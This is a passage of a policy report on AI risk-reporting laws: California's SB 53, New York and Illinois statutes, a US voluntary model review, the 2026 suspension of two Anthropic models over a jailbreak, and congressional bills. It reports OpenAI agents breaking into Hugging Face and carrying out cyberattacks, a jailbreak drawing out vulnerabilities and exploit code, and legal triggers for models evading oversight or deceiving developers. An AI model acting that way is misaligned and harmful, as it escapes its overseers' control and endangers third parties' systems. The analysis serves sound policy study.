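California, like South Korea, requires developers to report the results of their risk assessments, but it leaves the method and much of the timing to the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish risk summaries when they release a model and to send Cal OES confidential summaries about the models they use internally.

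### Public summaries and confidential ones

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. It can include all this in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

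Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. It is not always clear whether this exception applies. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks more like ordinary use than evaluation. If it was ordinary use, Anthropic owed a transparency report as soon as the first partner had access, several weeks before it announced the model. Anthropic could argue that the early partners were mainly helping it evaluate the model.

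Only large frontier developers must submit the confidential summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the online portal that receives both the summaries and incident reports. Cal OES must restrict access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and those reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. If a company never releases a model, this summary may be the only account of the model's risks that the state receives.

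The $500 million revenue test for large developers suits the public reports better than the confidential ones. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold nothing would not have to report on internal use, even if it used its models only internally.

A large developer that fails to send a compliant summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If each missing summary counted as one violation, a company that skipped four in a year would risk a penalty of up to $4 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.02% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million.

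SB 53 also gives Cal OES much less direction on these summaries than on incident reports. Cal OES must review incident reports, may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and must produce an anonymised annual report about them. None of these clauses mentions the internal-use summaries. Cal OES can read the summaries, but nothing requires it to, and an official who found something alarming in one would have no express authority under SB 53 to warn a federal agency.

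### What "any assessment" requires

The duty requires a company to send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, so the duty guarantees a summary only if something else obliges the company to assess the risk.

The obligation to assess risk from internal use comes indirectly, through the safety framework. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to a list of topics. One is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Another is reviewing risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. If the developer commits in its framework to assessing every new model before staff start using it, skipping an assessment is itself a violation.

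Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly the company must assess internal use. A framework could therefore provide for one short assessment a year. The law also doesn't define "extensively" or "internal use", and a company could argue that running a model in a closed test environment is evaluation and not use.

A company might write that it does not assess internal use because it considers the risk negligible, and claim that this describes its approach. The attorney general would have a good argument against this, because the law presupposes that the company does some assessment, and a closing provision directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would probably reject such an outright refusal, but it would have much less basis for ruling against a company that had made an assessment and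 was accused of doing it superficially.

SB 53 does not list what the internal-use summary must contain, although it does so for transparency reports. Even an incident report must include a date, a description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A company could arguably comply by writing, "We assessed our internal use of frontier models this quarter and found no unacceptable catastrophic risk," without naming any model, test or result. Cal OES can ask for more through its portal, but SB 53 gives it no express power to make binding rules about the contents.

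The main protection against an empty summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is not limited to published documents. A company that sent that sentence just after rating an unreleased model as Critical would be taking a legal risk, unless it could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which it might be able to do. Because the summary concerns risk, a developer could find that a model can break into hardened systems, conclude that its access controls make misuse by staff unlikely, and truthfully report a low risk without mentioning the capability.

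The developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" one by telling Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the change, so a dispute about whether a schedule is reasonable would have to go to court. For example, OpenAI had evidently considered the risk of using GPT-6 Astra internally by August 2026, when it paused some internal work on the model. If it reported at the end of each calendar quarter, its next summary was due on 30 September, 55 days after it first concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level and 27 days after the rollout began. If it had chosen to report every six months, the summary might not be due until 31 December.

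The end of the clause might require faster reporting. The developer must follow a schedule "communicated in writing to the Office of Emergency Services with written updates, as appropriate". The natural reading is that the developer updates Cal OES about changes to the schedule. But the words could also mean that it must update the summaries when something important changes. On that reading, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability halfway through a quarter might have to report it before the next summary, and SB 53 would come close to requiring true capability notification. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

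### What the last amendments removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made more of this information public. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen late changes to the bill, one of which replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill using advice that Newsom had requested from a group of experts after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

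Several other changes also weakened the bill as a source of early warnings. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which could have shown whether companies were carrying out the assessments they had promised. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", so the final law has no separate term for what a model can do. The enacted findings still describe timely incident reporting as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but the reporting duty applies only when there is an incident.

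These changes came late enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to committee. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that at the hearing on 11 September, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side and two minutes per witness.

The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety if released. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from Cal OES. Anthropic supported the bill, including the confidential summaries, and told legislators that many frontier companies already followed the practices it required.

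The security concern is a good reason to keep details of a working exploit out of a public document, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole assessment, since SB 53 already lets companies redact their reports on deployed models. The legislature could have applied the same procedure to assessments of internal use. Outsiders would then at least have known which models a company had assessed and whether it had found a serious risk.

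### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53. Large developers will send quarterly summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the DIGIT office, a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, so it should have more experience than an emergency-management agency in examining companies' reports of their own risks.

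A developer covered by both laws will send similar documents to two states that may not see each other's files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could help if a company gave some states more detail than others, though each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

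Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, imposes broadly similar requirements from January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, groups it with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus built on published safety frameworks. The Illinois law's main addition is an annual independent compliance audit, which Tam says begins in 2028. If auditors check whether a company made the internal assessments that its framework promised, Illinois will partly avoid the weakness of California's "any assessment" wording.

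| Law | What the developer provides | To whom | When | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, deployed models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | Public, with redactions |
| California SB 53, internal use | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Secret |
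| New York RAISE Act, internal use | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | The DIGIT office in the Department of Financial Services | Quarterly, from January 2027 | Confidential |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, and risk summaries similar to California's | The public and state authorities | From January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 | Framework public |

### The first year in California

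There appears to be no public count of the internal-use summaries that Cal OES has received. Its portal page doesn't include one, and the annual reports that start in January 2027 need to cover only critical safety incidents. Outsiders may therefore never learn how many companies filed, which schedules they chose, or how long the summaries were.

The disputes that have become public are about documents outsiders could read. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes one from February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research, and the Midas Project claimed that a High cyber rating triggered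 them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not have it.

OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous. His view carries some weight, but he is not neutral. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists his group, under the name Encode Justice, among the bill's sponsors. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation.

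The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's system card. Nobody outside the company and the state could check an internal-use summary in the same way. The dispute also suggests that in an internal-use case, a company might draft a commitment and later argue about what it meant.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI itself revealed its agents' role. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state could have learned of the risk beforehand from OpenAI's internal-use summary, but only if OpenAI had assessed the risk that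 agents would escape from a test and had treated testing as internal use. Because the summaries are secret, the public can't tell whether OpenAI did either.

The following month, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible for the attacks, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI had told Cal OES about the risk.

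### Disclosure first, verification later

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. ARI points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The commitments can also be weak. In ARI's example, a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they are important. A company can also replace a stronger commitment with a weaker one if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

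ARI adds that SB 53 itself does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a deployed model. This slightly overstates the gap, because a company must follow its own framework, which has to describe how it responds to the risks it finds. But ARI is right if the company commits to little in its framework. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act is much closer to SB 53.

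Defenders of SB 53 reply that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to build an evidence base for later regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The saturated tests and revised capability thresholds of the past two years support his argument, since a law that fixed a particular test in 2024 would probably have been obsolete by 2026.

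This reply is more convincing for the public documents than for the secret ones. Researchers can compare published frameworks, and legislators can see which commitments companies dispute. The internal-use summaries are secret, so they can inform later rules only if the officials who read them pass on what they learn, and SB 53 sets up no regular way to do that. With little extra work, Cal OES could include in its annual report the number of summaries and the general kinds of risk they describe.

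The Carnegie report of November 2026 by Ziosi and others also defends disclosure as a source of evidence, and says California's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. But SB 53 itself contains little verification, and gives Cal OES no express right to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The report acknowledges that California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It also calls for stronger independent evaluation and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI.

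Some of the contributors have close ties to the institutions they discuss. One writer has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has moved to OpenAI. These ties give them useful knowledge of how the law works, but they are also a reason to seek more independent assessments.

California is already reconsidering its reliance on unverified disclosure. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work with experts on possible changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the proposals under study included independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce. The resulting report came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns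 of dangerous AI models* calls it *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* and describes a system in which licensed outside organisations would test models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings, so that the state would no longer depend entirely on companies' summaries of their own work.

The report also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. This would address internal use better than the present duty does, because a company would have computing power to report even if it had not assessed any risks. The figure would not show how dangerous the work was, but a sudden increase would give officials a reason to ask about it. The recommendations are not binding. From 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills to carry them out.

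## Voluntary notice and federal review in the United States since 2025

California's summaries are compulsory, but federal officials have depended mostly on what developers choose to tell them since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the federal duty without replacing it with another requirement. Developers have shared a fair amount under company promises and testing agreements. In June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which gave other developers reason to doubt that the review was optional.

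### What companies have promised

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had promised to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. It found two such promises. Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, one of the company's graded sets of safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The company kept this wording from the previous version of its framework.

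Anthropic's trigger for notifying the government was fairly clear, because a company has to decide which safeguards a model needs before it can apply them. Google DeepMind's left more to the company's judgement, because it applied only if the company concluded that a model had reached the relevant capability level, that the risk was still unmitigated, and that telling officials would make frontier AI safer. If Google DeepMind had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to 50 trusted organisations, it could have decided that the restriction mitigated the risk and told no one in government.

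Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Institute found no promise by OpenAI or Meta to tell a government about a dangerous capability, although both had agreed to tell competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and made further promises on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It will give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers. It will also notify officials when it identifies significant patterns of misuse or jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Access to a model is more useful to officials than a notice that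 it exists, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and has not committed to a specific timeframe.

OpenAI told officials about GPT-5.6 that same month, before launching it on 26 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement at launch that "we previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government. The statement does not commit OpenAI to doing the same for its next model.

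SB 53 can make some of these promises binding, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to notify the federal government and then fails to, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company could first remove the promise from its framework.

### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after declining to sign an earlier draft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was that the final order reduced the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could fit a 30-day review around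 their other pre-release work without delaying a launch.

The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' abilities in cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention training compute or revenue, so a small model from a small company could qualify if it was good enough at hacking.

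A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners with the government.

The 30 days of government access are counted back from the first release to outside partners, which can be much earlier than the public launch. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so a full 30 days of access would probably have begun in February. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September, access would have begun on 4 August. Officials could then have started testing the model before OpenAI concluded, two days later, that it could not rule out the Critical level.

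But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model the day before its release would still fit the wording. A model that a company keeps for its own use has no release date to count back from. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Joe O'Brien calls for the NSA to consider such models explicitly, because companies use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them.

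Officials who have the model can run their own tests, so they rely less on the developer's account of its own product. But the order does not require the developer to share its existing test results, so government testers could spend much of the month finding out what the company already knew. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming, though the order does not require them to answer.

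Just Security argues that Trump had little choice but to rule out mandatory licensing, because the order invokes no statute that could support a compulsory system and courts would quickly have blocked one. Trump could have tried the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but Trump's review goes further than a survey because the government receives the model itself.

### What the order leaves open

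According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations will do the technical work and with what resources. Theo Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's commentary, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

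Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks. The government can't test a model it has not received, so a company that suspects its model would qualify can avoid the designation by not asking.

The order also applies only to cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Sacks reads the order even more narrowly, as covering "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not incremental versions of existing models. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview might not count as a step-change under that reading, although it did better than the earlier one against AISI's simulated networks.

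The framework that agencies wrote under the order might answer some of these questions, but the White House has kept it from the public. In early August, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised it and would discuss it with companies, but gave no details (WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters beyond diplomacy because Britain's AISI produced some of the most useful public evidence about Mythos Preview.

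### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, and both were offline three days later. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign national, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
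| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The new information came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A duty to report capabilities might not have produced this information, because it concerned a weakness in the safeguards that outsiders had discovered.

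*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

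Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the jailbreak's results. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage, since anyone could have used another model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the government restored Fable 5 after Anthropic added a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Such a limited fix fits a narrow flaw better than it fits a cyber weapon.

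Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence, without first making a general rule. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

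Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The regulation he cited concerns such users in particular countries, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. These included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff.

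It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never obtains the model's weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's own rules don't treat potential access to a technology as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was plausible, but stronger for the weights than for ordinary use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court little to decide.

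### How the suspension ended, and what remains secret

The government and Anthropic held intense daily talks after the suspension, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). His letter of 30 June added that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. The controls had lasted 18 days.

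Those phrases could describe anything from a weekly phone call to a government veto over future launches. After the partial release, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. Anthropic's public promises of 30 June may be the whole arrangement or only the part it was willing to publish. The public has not seen Amazon's full report or any technical assessment by the government.

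Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)). The department may therefore have acted without formally consulting the NSA, which Trump had put in charge ten days earlier of judging models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the case for an emergency order was weak. The public record doesn't show when CAISI reached that view or whether anyone asked for it.

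### Voluntary notice after June

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had planned to open access immediately, but officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners, and it agreed. This delayed the wider launch by at least 12 days, to 8 July or later. No law required OpenAI to preview the model or accept the delay.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only and that the export controls contradict the June order. The second criticism is weaker than the first because the order's ban on licensing applies only to its own review provisions, and Lutnick used a separate export-control statute. In practice, this distinction does little to reassure developers, who may decline the review but know that the government once removed a rival's product from the market in an evening.

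The threat of a sudden ban after launch makes companies more likely to cooperate on models the government already knows about. Its effect on secret models is less certain. A developer with an alarming test result might tell officials early to avoid a ban, or might keep quiet because early notice could itself delay the launch. GPT-5.6 is some evidence that developers give early notice, but a company that kept quiet would leave no public trace.

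CAISI's agreements with developers cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so they partly fill the gap left by the June order. But they have a similar problem, because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter to Anthropic. A company that tells CAISI's testers about a weakness may wonder whether the export-control bureau will hear of it. The Congressional Research Service says the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did not provide for a public account of the testing.

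On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Auditors could find a dangerous capability that a company had missed or played down, but officials would learn of it only if someone told them.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and none of the mandatory proposals had become law by late November. By then, voluntary arrangements had given officials access to some of the most important models before release, which is more than the 2023 order required. But these arrangements depended on companies that were already willing to share information, and officials had no enforceable right to get it from the others. Companies that volunteered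 information also had no assurance about how the government would use it. Moran's bill would address both problems by requiring a report and barring agencies from using it to regulate the developer.

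## Bills in Congress that would make capabilities reportable

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, is the federal proposal closest to a pure capability notification. Three of its seven triggers concern capabilities: cyberattack, automated AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Three other proposals would get similar information to the government in different ways. The FRONTIER Act relies on scheduled summaries and outside evaluators, a draft bill by Anthropic relies mainly on evaluators, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal makes disclosure a condition of releasing a model.

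### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. It would have to give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities listed in the triggers, which makes coverage partly circular. If Commerce chose the ability to break into hardened systems as its threshold, the Act would cover a developer only once its model had the same capability the developer had to report. A developer that had not tested for that capability might not know the Act applied to it. Commerce could avoid this problem by using a compute threshold, which the words "or other" allow.

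The trigger for evading human oversight excludes behaviour that appears only because testers tried to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production. The capability triggers have no such exclusion, so a red team's successful break-in to a test network would count. If such test results didn't count, the duty would rarely apply to unreleased models, since nearly all the evidence about them comes from tests.

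The trigger for AI research is narrower than the other two. The model must have demonstrated its ability "when unprompted", and the developer must know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Engineers normally give a model its research tasks. Read literally, the trigger would not cover Astra's bug-fixing results, because OpenAI had assigned it the bugs. The drafters may have meant research without step-by-step direction. Commerce could close this gap, because the Act lets it add other capabilities by regulation.

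The seven-day deadline is a maximum, which Commerce could shorten. It would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report would only have to include what the developer knew at the time, and supplements would follow, so a company would have little excuse for waiting until it had finished testing. Commerce could also subpoena witnesses and inspect records to check compliance. It might then be able to tell from test logs and internal messages when the developer first had a reasonable belief, which outsiders could not work out in the case of Astra.

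Commerce would have to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of imminent or ongoing risks within 48 hours, and of any supplemental report within 30 days. As drafted, the bill would not require Commerce to tell Congress about an ordinary first report with no supplement. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran described the 48-hour rule as covering evidence that a model can improve itself, but in the text the rule depends on how soon the harm might come, not on the type of capability.

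### Limits on using a report against the developer

The Act would exempt reports from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in court or in an administrative proceeding. Neither federal agencies nor state and local governments could use reports to regulate or punish the developer.

These limits are meant to let a company describe a dangerous model without giving the government evidence to use against it. However, agencies could still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose a developer reported that its model could break into banks, and Commerce replied by demanding an export licence, as it did with Anthropic in June. The developer would object that this was regulation, but Commerce would have the stronger argument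 that it was preventing a risk, because the Act says nothing in the restrictions limits preventive use. The Act would therefore probably not have protected a company from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

A developer would also remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove it with independent information. Companies record most test results in the ordinary course of development, not solely for a report, so a plaintiff could still ask a court for them.

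Another objection is that the limits protect companies too much. An official who learned from a report that a company had ignored its own safety framework could not bring a case on that basis. Without the protection, though, the company might have written a vaguer report, and the official would be no better off. This reply is plausible, but it depends on companies trusting the protection, and the exception for preventing risks gives them some reason not to.

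### The FRONTIER Act's summaries and evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft they released in June. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had motivated her to support the draft. The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents, so the discovery of such capabilities would not trigger it.

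The bill would require developers to send the Commerce Department a summary every three months of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement, modelled on California's SB 53, is the bill's closest equivalent to a capability notification from developers. It improves on California's version because a developer could choose a different schedule only if a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security agreed, and the Under Secretary would have to review every summary. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a "cyber weapon", so a model that gave a criminal a working exploit could count. But like California's, the summary would describe risk and might leave out the capability itself.

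The summaries would be required of large frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. As in California, a laboratory with no sales would not have to submit them.

The 72 hours would begin when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" had occurred. The LessWrong commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and certain forms of deception against the developer. A developer would probably have to report that a model had broken out of its test environment, but would not have to report merely finding that a model was able to do so.

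Outside evaluators could partly fill this gap. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator licensed by Commerce and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluator would send assessments to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If "emergent model capabilities" or other new information led it to determine that its earlier finding of adequate safeguards was no longer valid, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If it found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

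The developer therefore could not keep such a finding from Commerce by delaying its own report. The evaluator would also have a reason to report, because it could lose its licence for failing to identify inadequate safeguards in a model it had verified. But a dangerous capability alone would not require a report if the evaluator thought the safeguards were good enough. The first evaluations might not begin until about 18 months after enactment, because Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator.

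### Emergency orders

Unlike Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order supported by written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings.

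A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of that length could end before the Secretary decided or a court reviewed it. The developer would receive the reasons in writing, and Congress would receive the order within three days.

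The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not rule out another letter like the one in June, because the Commerce Department could argue that its stated concern then, foreign military intelligence, was a different ground.

The LessWrong commentary objects that the bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. The high threshold guards against officials acting too quickly on disputed evidence, as the June suspension showed they might. But a finding that a model could cause $900 million in damage would fall below the threshold, and officials would have to rely on persuasion or other laws.

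### Anthropic's draft and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

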